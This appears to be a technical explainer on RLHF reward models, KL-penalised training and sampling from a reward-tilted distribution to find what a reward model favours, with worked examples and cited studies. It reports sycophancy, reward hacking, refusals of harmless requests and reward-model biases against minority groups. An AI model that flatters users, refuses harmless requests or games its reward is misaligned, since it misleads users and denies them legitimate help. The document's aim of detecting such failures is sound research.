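# Sampling from a reward-tilted language model to find out what a reward model prefers

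## Base models, reward models and training with a KL penalty

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response as input and outputs one number, which is meant to be higher for responses that people like better. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot's language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the kinds of responses that score highly more common. RLHF shaped the style of ChatGPT and most later chatbots, but it can also give a chatbot unwanted habits, such as padding its answers or flattering the user.

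Sampling from a reward-tilted language model is a way to look for such habits before RLHF training begins. Researchers shift the existing language model's output towards responses that the reward model scores highly, then check what has become more common. The idea comes from the mathematics of RLHF.

### The language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022) treat a language model as a probability distribution over complete sequences. For a prompt x and a response y, π(y|x) is the probability that the model π answers x with y, and these probabilities add up to one over all possible responses. Answering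 a prompt means drawing one response from this distribution. If a model answers a question politely seven times in ten, the probabilities of all the polite responses to that question add up to 0.7.

The word "base" can be confusing here. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses it for the raw pretrained network, which has only learned to predict the next token of mostly web text. Such a network continues a text rather than really answering it. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. The first part of that further training is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train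 the network to imitate examples of good answers.

RLHF starts from a model and measures how far training moves away from it. Korbak and colleagues call this starting model π0 and have a pretrained model in mind. Lambert reports that in practice it is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. From here on, we use "base model" to mean π0, whatever training it has had, and say which kind it is where the difference matters. It often does, because a raw pretrained model and an instruction-tuned one put their probability on very different responses to the same prompt.

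### From comparisons to scores

In the classic recipe, developers first instruction-tune a pretrained model, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made the recipe standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third, by Lambert's account. Current models go through many more rounds, and much of their reinforcement learning now uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a maths answer or a piece of code is right. Developers still use reward models for qualities that no program can check.

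Raters compare responses because comparing is easier than grading. A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). The choice of pairs limits what the reward model can learn. If every rejected answer is plainly bad, it can learn about obvious faults but very little about subtle ones.

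To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually take a copy of the instruction-tuned model and add a small output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y). They then need a rule that connects two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one response over the other. Nearly everyone uses a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry studied in 1952:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)]))

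Suppose the reward model scores one response 2.0 and another 0.5. The gap is 1.5 and exp(−1.5) is about 0.223, so the probability that the first response is preferred is 1/(1 + 0.223), or about 82%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

For each pair of responses in the data, the reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, so less probable choices give a higher loss. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the rater chose the first response and 1.70 if the rater chose the second. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones.

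The comparisons determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at 1.5, so the probability is still 82% and the loss does not change. Zhao proves more generally that adding any amount c(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x leaves every preference probability unchanged, even if the amount differs between prompts. A score of 3 on a cooking question and a score of 1 on a legal question therefore do not show that the cooking answer is better, or even that it is good.

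The Bradley-Terry rule also makes strong assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists. Preferences have to be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single number has to capture everything that matters about a response. The choice can depend only on the difference between scores, not on who the annotator is. Real raters often break these conditions. Korbak and colleagues report that pairs of annotators in early RLHF work agreed 68% of the time in the 2020 experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, and 72% of the time for InstructGPT. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness and some from people wanting different things, but the rule treats all of it as noise around one true score.

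Applying the Bradley-Terry rule to text also stretches it beyond its classic use, which is to rank players in a competition by giving each one a number for ability. Later statisticians predicted ability from a player's features. A reward model is an extreme case of this, because it has to score responses that no rater saw, from the text alone. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that existing theory about neural-network regression does not carry over directly, because a single network must score every prompt and response, and the choice probability comes from passing both members of a pair through it.

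The scores for responses outside the rated pairs therefore depend on how the network generalizes. In Zhao's example, a rater compares two answers to a medical question and picks the more cautious one over a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution or minded length, or which of two longer answers the same rater would have picked. Many reward functions fit that comparison. A large dataset narrows the possible scores, but only for the kinds of response it contains.

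### KL divergence

The last step of RLHF changes the language model, and developers want to limit how much. For this they need a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

The sum is over all responses y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new model π to its probability under π0, where the responses are drawn from π.

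Take a prompt with only two possible responses, a short one and a long one. The base model gives the short one with probability 0.8 and the long one with probability 0.2. After training, the new model gives each with probability 0.5. Then

KL = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 nats.

The KL divergence between two identical distributions is zero. People often call it "KL distance", but it is not a true distance, because swapping the two models changes the result (here to 0.193). RLHF puts the new model first, which heavily penalizes responses that the base model rarely gives. If the new model always gave the long response, its divergence from the base model would be log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats. If the base model gave that response only one time in a million, the divergence would be 13.8 nats.

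### The training objective

RLHF looks for the language model π that maximises

J(π) = (average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

averaged over a set of prompts. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the base model. A small β makes movement cheap and lets the reward dominate. In the two-response example, let the reward model give the long response a score of 1 and the short one a score of 0:

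| Model | Chance of long response | Average reward | KL from base (nats) | J with β = 1 | J with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.277 | 0.478 |
| Always long | 1 | 1 | 1.609 | −0.609 | 0.839 |

With β = 1 the even split beats both of the others. With β = 0.1 the model that always gives the long response wins easily. The same reward model thus leads to a mild taste for length or to nothing but length, depending on β. (The arbitrary constant in the scores does no harm here. It adds the same amount to the average reward of every candidate model, so the ranking stays the same.)

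Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is needed because without it (β = 0), a language model can maximise reward by putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. They stress that this would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly, so the flaw is in the objective rather than the scores. In experiments on translation, summarisation and dialogue, models showed a milder form of this collapse, becoming repetitive and less fluent as their reward rose. Zhao adds that the penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be meaningful. Most RLHF implementations still include a KL penalty in 2026, according to Lambert, but many training runs for mathematical and other reasoning have dropped it.

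Two popular algorithms for the optimisation are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Both draw responses from the current model, score them, and adjust the network's weights so that responses that scored higher than expected become more likely. Both also limit how much any one update can gain and count the KL penalty against the reward. They differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. PPO trains a second network to predict it, while GRPO uses the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. The resulting language model is called the trained policy.

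### The question

A reward model outputs scores without explanations. Its developers know which comparisons it was trained on and what they told the raters to look for, but they seldom know everything it learned. In Zhao's example, raters prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications, the reward model learns that length predicts preference, and the trained policy then writes needlessly long answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the general problem, which researchers call reward hacking, as models reaching high scores without getting better at the tasks people want done.

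Developers have tended to find out what a reward model prefers after training. Lambert lists familiar signs of these preferences in early chatbots: stock phrases such as "Certainly!", hedging, too many apologies, and refusals of harmless requests. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with users so readily that it congratulated one who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce this behavior when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive.

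Waiting for a finished model also takes a lot of time and compute. The Allen Institute for AI spent about five days on the final reinforcement learning runs for its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, and lost at least one of those days to instability. It then continued its best run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. This extension used verifiable rewards, so it is only a rough guide to the compute needed for a run against a reward model. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs.

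When a trained policy behaves strangely, the cause is hard to identify. The reward model may have been too crude to fit the preferences, it may have overfitted its data, or the optimiser may have done a poor job. Lambert calls it an open question which of these errors produces which failure. Korbak and colleagues offer a way to separate the possibilities. The objective J has an exact solution, the base model's distribution reweighted by an exponential of the reward, and that solution exists whether or not anyone trains a network to imitate it. Choosing this target distribution is therefore a separate problem from reaching it, and training is only one way to reach it.

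The other way is to sample. The simplest version that Korbak and colleagues mention is filtering, which means drawing responses from the base model until one is acceptable. With a reward model, one can instead draw many responses to each prompt from the base model, score them all, and then either keep the highest scorer in each batch (best-of-n) or give every response a weight that grows with its score. Comparing the favoured responses with ordinary ones shows whether they are longer, contain more bullet points or agree more often with the user. Sampling requires no further training of the language model, and the same scored responses can be used to try both a mild tilt and a strong one.

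## The reward-tilted distribution

For a prompt x, the language model that maximises the KL-penalised objective J gives each response y the probability

q(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) calls q the "reward-tilted distribution". We call the factor exp(r/β) a response's weight. It multiplies the response's probability under the base model, and it is larger for higher scores.

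Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces how Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) reached it in control theory and Ziebart (2010) in reinforcement learning. Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

### Four responses

Suppose a user states a false belief and the base model has only four possible responses. It can correct the user briefly, correct the user at length, agree with the error, or produce an odd text full of praise that takes no position on the belief. The table gives the base model's probabilities, the reward model's scores, and the tilted probabilities for four values of β.

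| Response | Reward | Base model | β = 10 | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correction | 1.0 | 50.0% | 48.1% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| Long correction | 2.0 | 20.0% | 21.3% | 26.4% | 31.6% | 21.7% |
| Agreement | 1.5 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 29.9% | 27.8% | 11.6% |
| Odd praise | 4.0 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Average reward | | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.80 | 3.06 |
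| Break-even reward | | | 1.39 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.96 |

Each probability in the β = 1 column is the base probability times the exponential of the reward, divided by the sum of these products, Z. The products are 0.50 · 2.718 = 1.359 for the short correction, 0.20 · 7.389 = 1.478 for the long one, 0.29 · 4.482 = 1.300 for agreement and 0.01 · 54.60 = 0.546 for the praise. They add up to Z = 4.683, so agreement gets 1.300/4.683, or 27.8%.

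The last row shows why agreement first rises a little and then falls. A response gains probability when its weight exp(r/β) is greater than Z, that is, when its reward is greater than β · log Z. This break-even reward rises as the tilt gets stronger. Agreement's reward of 1.5 is above it at β = 2 but not at β = 1, while the long correction's reward of 2.0 is still slightly above it at β = 0.5.

### Why this is the optimum

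Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π0(y)]

Since r(y) is the same as β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm and the two sums become one:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

This is nearly a KL divergence. The only trouble is that the values in the inner denominator add up to Z and not to one. By the definition of q, though, that denominator equals Z · q(y). Substituting this, and using the fact that the probabilities π(y) add up to one, gives

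J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q)

The term β · log Z is the same for every candidate model π, so the best model is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ q). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. (This follows from log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, which gives −KL(π ‖ q) = Σ π(y) · log[q(y)/π(y)] ≤ Σ [q(y) − π(y)] ≤ 0.) The unique optimum is therefore q, and the maximum of J is β · log Z, the break-even reward from the table.

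The example confirms this at β = 1, where log Z = 1.544. The tilted distribution has an average reward of 1.804 and a KL penalty of 0.260, which leaves 1.544. The base model has no penalty, but its average reward is only 1.375. A model that always produced the odd praise would have a reward of 4.0 and a penalty of log(1/0.01) = 4.605, which leaves −0.605.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, and Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, give a more mechanical proof. They set the derivative of J with respect to each π(y) to zero, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the total probability at one, and find that log[π(y)/π0(y)] must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. J is strictly concave, so the maximum is unique.

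The KL proof has the advantage of also covering models that miss the optimum. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out, such a model has a J below the maximum by exactly the penalty coefficient times KL(π ‖ q). If a network cannot represent q, perfectly successful training would therefore end at the representable model with the smallest KL(π ‖ q).

Both proofs need Z to be finite, which Fan ensures by assuming that rewards have an upper bound. The optimum gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the base model, regardless of the strength of the tilt or the response's reward.

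### The base model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior distribution in light of evidence. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence given that possibility, then rescales the results to add up to one. In their reading, the base model π0 is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward function, and q is the posterior. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, extends this reading to alignment generally, treating it as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer.

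In some cases, tilting by the reward is literally the same as conditioning the base model on a property of the text. Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no "optimality variable" and let the probability of "yes" for a text y be exp(r(y)). A probability cannot exceed one, so the reward must never be positive. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and at β = 1 the tilted distribution is exactly the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive. A hard rule, such as that a dialogue system must never curse, is even simpler because it gives clean texts weight one and all others weight zero. The clean texts keep their relative frequencies, so the system does not degenerate.

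With a reward model trained on comparisons, the Bayesian language is only an analogy, because the Bradley-Terry rule gives meaning only to differences between scores. The odd praise in the example has a weight of 54.6 at β = 1, which is too large to be a probability. Subtracting 4 from all four scores would bring every weight to one or less without changing q, but nobody has defined or observed the event whose probability they would represent.

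The coefficient β is another problem for a literal Bayesian reading. It sets the strength of the evidence and is chosen by a developer, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference that strength comes from the data and a model of how they arose. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 squares every weight, as if the same evidence had arrived a second time. Fan therefore uses the more careful terms "generalized Bayes update" for the formula and "pseudo-likelihood" for exp(r/β).

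Korbak and colleagues admit that their view is incomplete. It does not explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues (2022), the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. It also offers little guidance on choosing training settings.

The analogy still helps in interpreting samples. A trait can be common in q because the reward model scores it highly, or because it was already common in the base model, so the relevant measure is how much its frequency changes from the base model to q. At β = 1, agreement makes up 27.8% of q, but this does not show that the reward model favours agreement, since the base model agreed 29% of the time.

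### Odds between two responses

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. For two responses to the same prompt, however, Z cancels:

q(y1)/q(y2) = [π0(y1)/π0(y2)] · exp([r(y1) − r(y2)]/β)

The base model gives 0.58 agreements for every short correction. Agreement scores 0.5 higher, so the tilt multiplies this ratio by exp(0.5) = 1.65 at β = 1, which raises it to 0.96, and by exp(1) = 2.72 at β = 0.5, which raises it to 1.58. As β falls, agreement becomes more likely relative to the short correction, even while its share of the total shrinks because the long correction and the odd praise grow relative to it.

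At β = 1, the multiplier equals the odds in the Bradley-Terry rule. For a gap of 0.5, the reward model predicts that 62% of raters will prefer the agreement, which is odds of 1.65 to 1. A smaller β makes the multiplier much larger. At β = 0.1, the same mild preference multiplies the ratio by exp(5), or about 148.

Small errors in the scores grow in the same way. If a bias adds δ to the score gap between two responses, it multiplies their odds by exp(δ/β). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to raters whose state shifts their judgements. The effect of independent deviations that average to zero shrinks as labels accumulate, but a systematic shift can persist in the reward model and change the relative odds of responses. The paper leaves open how large this effect is in real RLHF systems.

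One can also run the formula backwards. Rearranging it gives

r(y) = β · log[q(y)/π0(y)] + β · log Z

In the example at β = 1, the short correction's probability falls from 50% to 29.0%. The logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is −0.544, and adding log Z = 1.544 recovers the correction's reward of 1.0. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds a training method on this equation. The method substitutes the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry rule, where the unknown Z cancels, and fits a language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

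The reversed formula also shows that any distribution over the base model's responses is the tilted distribution for some reward. For a target p, that reward is r(y) = β · log[p(y)/π0(y)]. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses a reward of this kind, which is positive where the base model gives an output less probability than the target does and negative where it gives more. The usual preference reward model does not correct for how often the base model already produces a response, so the base model's tendencies carry over into q.

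### What changes the tilt and what does not

As β grows, q approaches the base model because every weight exp(r/β) approaches one. The probability of the highest-scoring response approaches one as β shrinks towards zero. In the example, the odd praise has 59.3% of the probability at β = 0.5 and 99.2% at β = 0.25. If several responses tie for the highest score, they share all the probability in this limit, in proportion to their base probabilities.

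The penalty therefore slows the collapse onto top-scoring text but doesn't remove its cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes KL regularisation as an opposing force that needs careful tuning. The table shows how sensitive that tuning can be, since lowering β from 2 to 0.5 turns the praise from a rare response into the most common one.

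Adding the same constant c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change q, because it multiplies each weight and Z by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β). The raters' comparisons don't determine these constants, so it is useful that q doesn't depend on them. A bonus given only to some responses, such as 0.5 for agreement, would change the tilt.

Doubling every reward is the same as halving β, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. In the example, it would turn the β = 1 column into the β = 0.5 column and cut agreement from 27.8% to 11.6%. The same β can therefore produce a slight tilt with one reward model and an extreme tilt with another. Unlike the constant, the scale is not arbitrary, since Bradley-Terry training ties it to the reward model's confidence. If all scores doubled, a predicted preference of 82% would become 95%. An overconfident reward model therefore tilts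 the base model too strongly.

The tilted distribution depends on the spacing between scores as well as their order. Suppose the reward model scored the odd praise at 2.1 instead of 4.0. It would still be the highest-scoring response, but its probability at β = 0.5 would fall from 59.3% to 3.2%.

### When a trait becomes more common

With four responses, one can simply calculate every probability. Real responses are too numerous for that, so researchers ask about traits instead. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how the tilt changes a trait. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so the formulas below convert it.)

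Let g(y) measure the trait. It can be a number, such as a score for politeness, or it can be 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the rest. Write w(y) for the weight exp(r(y)/β). For any bounded g, their Theorem 1 states that

(average of g under q) − (average of g under π0) = Cov(g, w) / Z

The covariance, taken over responses from the base model, is the average of g · w minus the product of the averages of g and w. It is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to have larger weights.

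The proof starts from the definition of Z as the average of w under π0. The average of g under q is the sum over y of g(y) · π0(y) · w(y)/Z, which is the base-model average of g · w, divided by Z. Subtracting the base-model average of g and putting both terms over Z gives a numerator equal to the average of g · w minus the average of g times the average of w, which is the covariance of g and w under π0.

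Z is always positive, so the trait becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponential weight under the base model. This result is exact for every β. Shapira and colleagues also prove a version for best-of-n, where a power of the response's reward quantile replaces the exponential weight.

For a yes-or-no trait the formula becomes easier to interpret. Let p be the share of base-model responses with the trait, m1 the average weight among those responses, and m0 the average weight among the others. The tilted share is p · m1/Z, and Z is p · m1 + (1 − p) · m0. Subtracting p gives their Corollary 2:

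change in share = p · (1 − p) · (m1 − m0) / Z

The sign of the change depends only on m1 − m0, the exponential-moment gap. In the example at β = 1, agreement has an average weight of 4.48, and the other three responses have an average weight of (1.359 + 1.478 + 0.546)/0.71 = 4.76. The gap is −0.283, so the formula gives a change of 0.29 · 0.71 · (−0.283)/4.683 = −0.012, and agreement falls from 29.0% to 27.8%.

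Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor p · (1 − p) that there will be almost no amplification if the base model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. This is right for moderate weights but can fail when the tilt is strong. For the odd praise, p · (1 − p) is only 0.0099, but at β = 0.5 its weight is 2,981 and its probability rises from 1% to 59.3%.

For a set of prompts, one calculates Cov(g, w)/Z separately for each prompt and averages the results. Pooling all the responses and correlating the trait with the score would be a mistake. If the reward model gave higher scores to every response about cooking, and cooking answers were long, the pooled data would suggest a preference for length. The tilt would not show this effect, because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

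### The gap in mean reward

Comparing average rewards can mislead, though it is simpler than working with the exponential weights. In the example, agreement scores 1.5 and the other responses average 0.94/0.71 = 1.324, a mean gap of 0.176 in favour of agreement.

This comparison works for weak tilts. When r/β is small, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in a trait is close to Cov(g, r)/β. For a yes-or-no trait this equals p · (1 − p) · (mean gap)/β, so the change has the same sign as the mean gap. By Theorem 2, if the covariance between the trait and the reward is positive on average over the prompts, the trait becomes more common under any sufficiently weak tilt. The theorem does not give a threshold for how weak the tilt must be.

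| β | Change in agreement predicted from the mean gap | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.4 points | +0.3 points |
| 2 | +1.8 points | +0.9 points |
| 1 | +3.6 points | −1.2 points |
| 0.5 | +7.3 points | −17.4 points |

The prediction is nearly right at β = 10 and has the wrong sign at β = 1. The exact change turns negative when β falls below about 1.23.

Much of the discrepancy comes from the odd praise. It makes up only 1.4% of the responses that do not agree with the user, so it barely affects their average reward, but it contributes 16% of their average weight at β = 1 and 67% at β = 0.5. If the base model could not produce the praise, agreement would rise from 29.3% of the remaining responses to 31.4% at β = 1. At β = 0.5, it would still fall slightly, to 28.5%, because the long correction also outscores agreement.

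Shapira and colleagues construct a cleaner case of the same effect. Every response with the trait has a reward of 1. Responses without it have a reward of 0, except for a small fraction η with a high reward R. If η · R is less than 1, the mean gap favours the trait, but a strong enough tilt always reverses the result. With η = 0.01 and R = 4, responses without the trait have an average reward of 0.04, but they gain share once β falls below about 0.69.

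The underlying proof also shows that, at any tilt strength, the derivative of the average of g under q with respect to 1/β is the covariance of g and r under q. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same result and calls it the standard covariance identity under exponential tilting. At 1/β = 0, q is the base model, which gives Theorem 2. At stronger tilts, q already favors high-reward responses, so agreement keeps rising only while its reward of 1.5 is above the average reward under q. That average passes 1.5 at β ≈ 2.3, where agreement peaks at 29.9%. The average reward never falls as the tilt strengthens, because its derivative is the variance of r under q, which cannot be negative.

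A few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can make sycophancy grow under a strong tilt, even though corrections score better on average. The measured rate also depends heavily on how one labels the odd praise. If the person checking the samples counted it as agreement, because it flatters the user, the base rate would be 30%, and the tilted rate would be 39% at β = 1 and 71% at β = 0.5.

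## What it means for a reward model to prefer something

"This reward model prefers apologies" can mean that adding an apology to a response raises its score. It can also mean that the highest-scoring response contains an apology, or that apologies become more common when the reward tilts the base model. We call these pairwise preference, top preference and preference under tilting. One can hold when another doesn't, even for the same reward model and prompt.

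The four responses to the user with a false belief show this. The reward model prefers agreement, which scores 1.5, to the short correction, which scores 1.0, and it scores the odd praise highest, at 4.0. But at β = 1, the long correction gains the most probability, rising from 20.0% to 31.6%, while agreement becomes slightly less likely.

A trait can even raise the score of every response and still become less common. Suppose a base model apologises mostly when its answer is poor, and a reward model gives any answer 0.3 points more if it opens with an apology:

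| Response | Reward | Base model | Tilted, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0 | 40% | 64.4% |
| Apology, then good answer | 2.3 | 10% | 21.7% |
| Poor answer | 0.0 | 10% | 2.2% |
| Apology, then poor answer | 0.3 | 40% | 11.8% |

Tilting reduces apologies from 50% of responses to 33.5%, because the reward model rewards good answers far more than apologies and this base model seldom apologises before a good answer. The top-scoring response does contain an apology, so when the tilt is very strong (β below about 0.22), apologies become more common than in the base model.

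Pairwise preference shows how one change to a response would affect its score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measures it by editing a response to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. The reward models and other automated evaluators in its experiments preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Top preference shows where a search would end if only the score limited it. Preference under tilting shows what KL-penalised training would, in the ideal case, make more common when starting from a particular base model.

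### Ranking every one-word answer

There are normally too many possible responses to search them all for the top one. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives more than 16 billion two-token responses alone. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) made a complete search feasible by limiting responses to one token, a method they call exhaustive token search.

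The researchers chose ten open reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. Nine came from the top twenty and had between 3 and 27 billion parameters, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion. Four are based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama, including word fragments, foreign words, emoji and pieces of code.

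Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The one built from Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56, and put "sonder" above "wonder" and "hope". (The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.) The one built from Llama put "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top.

The bottom of the rankings differed too. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. But the Llama-based model gave its second-lowest score to "homosexuals", and the Gemma-based model also put words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in the rejected responses of the training data, and that the reward models therefore learned to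 give them low scores in any context.

To compare the reward models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They had each reward model score more than 7,000 items from the site. The average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.55, which means they ordered a random pair of items the same way about 78% of the time. The average correlation between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, or roughly 65% agreement. Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. "Black people" was about 200th in the human ranking and had an average rank of 6,591 among the reward models.

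The rankings also depended on the wording of the prompt. Many tokens scored badly both when the researchers asked for the best thing ever and when they asked for the worst, and a few, including "sonder" and "depends", scored well on both, so one ranking was not simply the reverse of the other. More common English words tended to score higher in all ten reward models on the "best" prompt, eight on "greatest" and seven on "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which might explain the effect on the two positive prompts. After the researchers corrected for sentiment, the effect remained in only two models on "best" and five on "greatest", but it appeared in eight on "worst".

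### Values from the parent model

Since a reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, the common words' advantage could be a leftover from that network's training to predict text. We call the language model that developers turned into the reward model its parent. (Many papers call it the reward model's base model, but here that term is reserved for the model one samples from, which may be a different one.)

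In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how the parent affects a reward model's preferences, using 54 variations of the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" prompts. They used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". On the positive prompts, reward models with a Llama parent ranked agency words higher than those with a Gemma parent did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group.

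The parent models differ in the same way. Llama gives agency words relatively more probability than Gemma does, both before and after instruction tuning. To rule out differences in preference data as the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and the same 77,000 or so comparisons. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first third of training and then persisted. In other runs, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models with a Qwen parent leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with the other two.

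The scores therefore reflect the parent's influence as well as the raters' choices. That influence is already in the reward model's weights, so it remains even in an exhaustive search, which leaves out the base model that a developer wants to train.

### What is gained and lost without the base model

Exhaustive search has no sampling error and doesn't depend on sampling settings such as temperature. It also covers the bottom of the ranking. Hardly any language model would answer "homosexuals" when asked for the greatest thing ever, so sampling would be unlikely to reveal how badly the word scores.

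But many high-scoring responses are ones that no chatbot would write. Christian and colleagues searched for longer responses with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best response. For the Gemma-based model, it raised the score on the "greatest thing" prompt from 4.56 for "LOVE" to 9.45 for the word "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it. A longer response to a similar question ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" We can learn from such strings how the reward model scores kinds of text that raters never compared. Christian and colleagues say it remains unclear how these quirks interact with the base model and the KL penalty during training.

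The base Gemma 2 27B model's most probable answers to the "greatest thing" prompt include "Pizza", "Chocolate" and "Love", along with the beginnings of longer sentences, such as "The". The reward models rank neither food near the top, but both would still be fairly common in samples under a mild tilt.

A rare word, on the other hand, may stay rare despite a high score. Suppose a base model answers "Love" 30% of the time and "sonder" once in a million, and a reward model scores "sonder" one point higher. "Love" starts out 300,000 times as common. The tilt multiplies the odds in favour of "sonder" by exp(1/β), so "sonder" overtakes "Love" only when β is below 1/log(300,000), or about 0.08. Exhaustive search would rank "sonder" above "Love" but would not show that only an extreme tilt could make it the more common answer.

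Christian and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the reversed formula for the tilted distribution to express the difference between Llama and Gemma as an implicit reward. This reward is the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probabilities under the two models. Some of the largest values belonged to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities.

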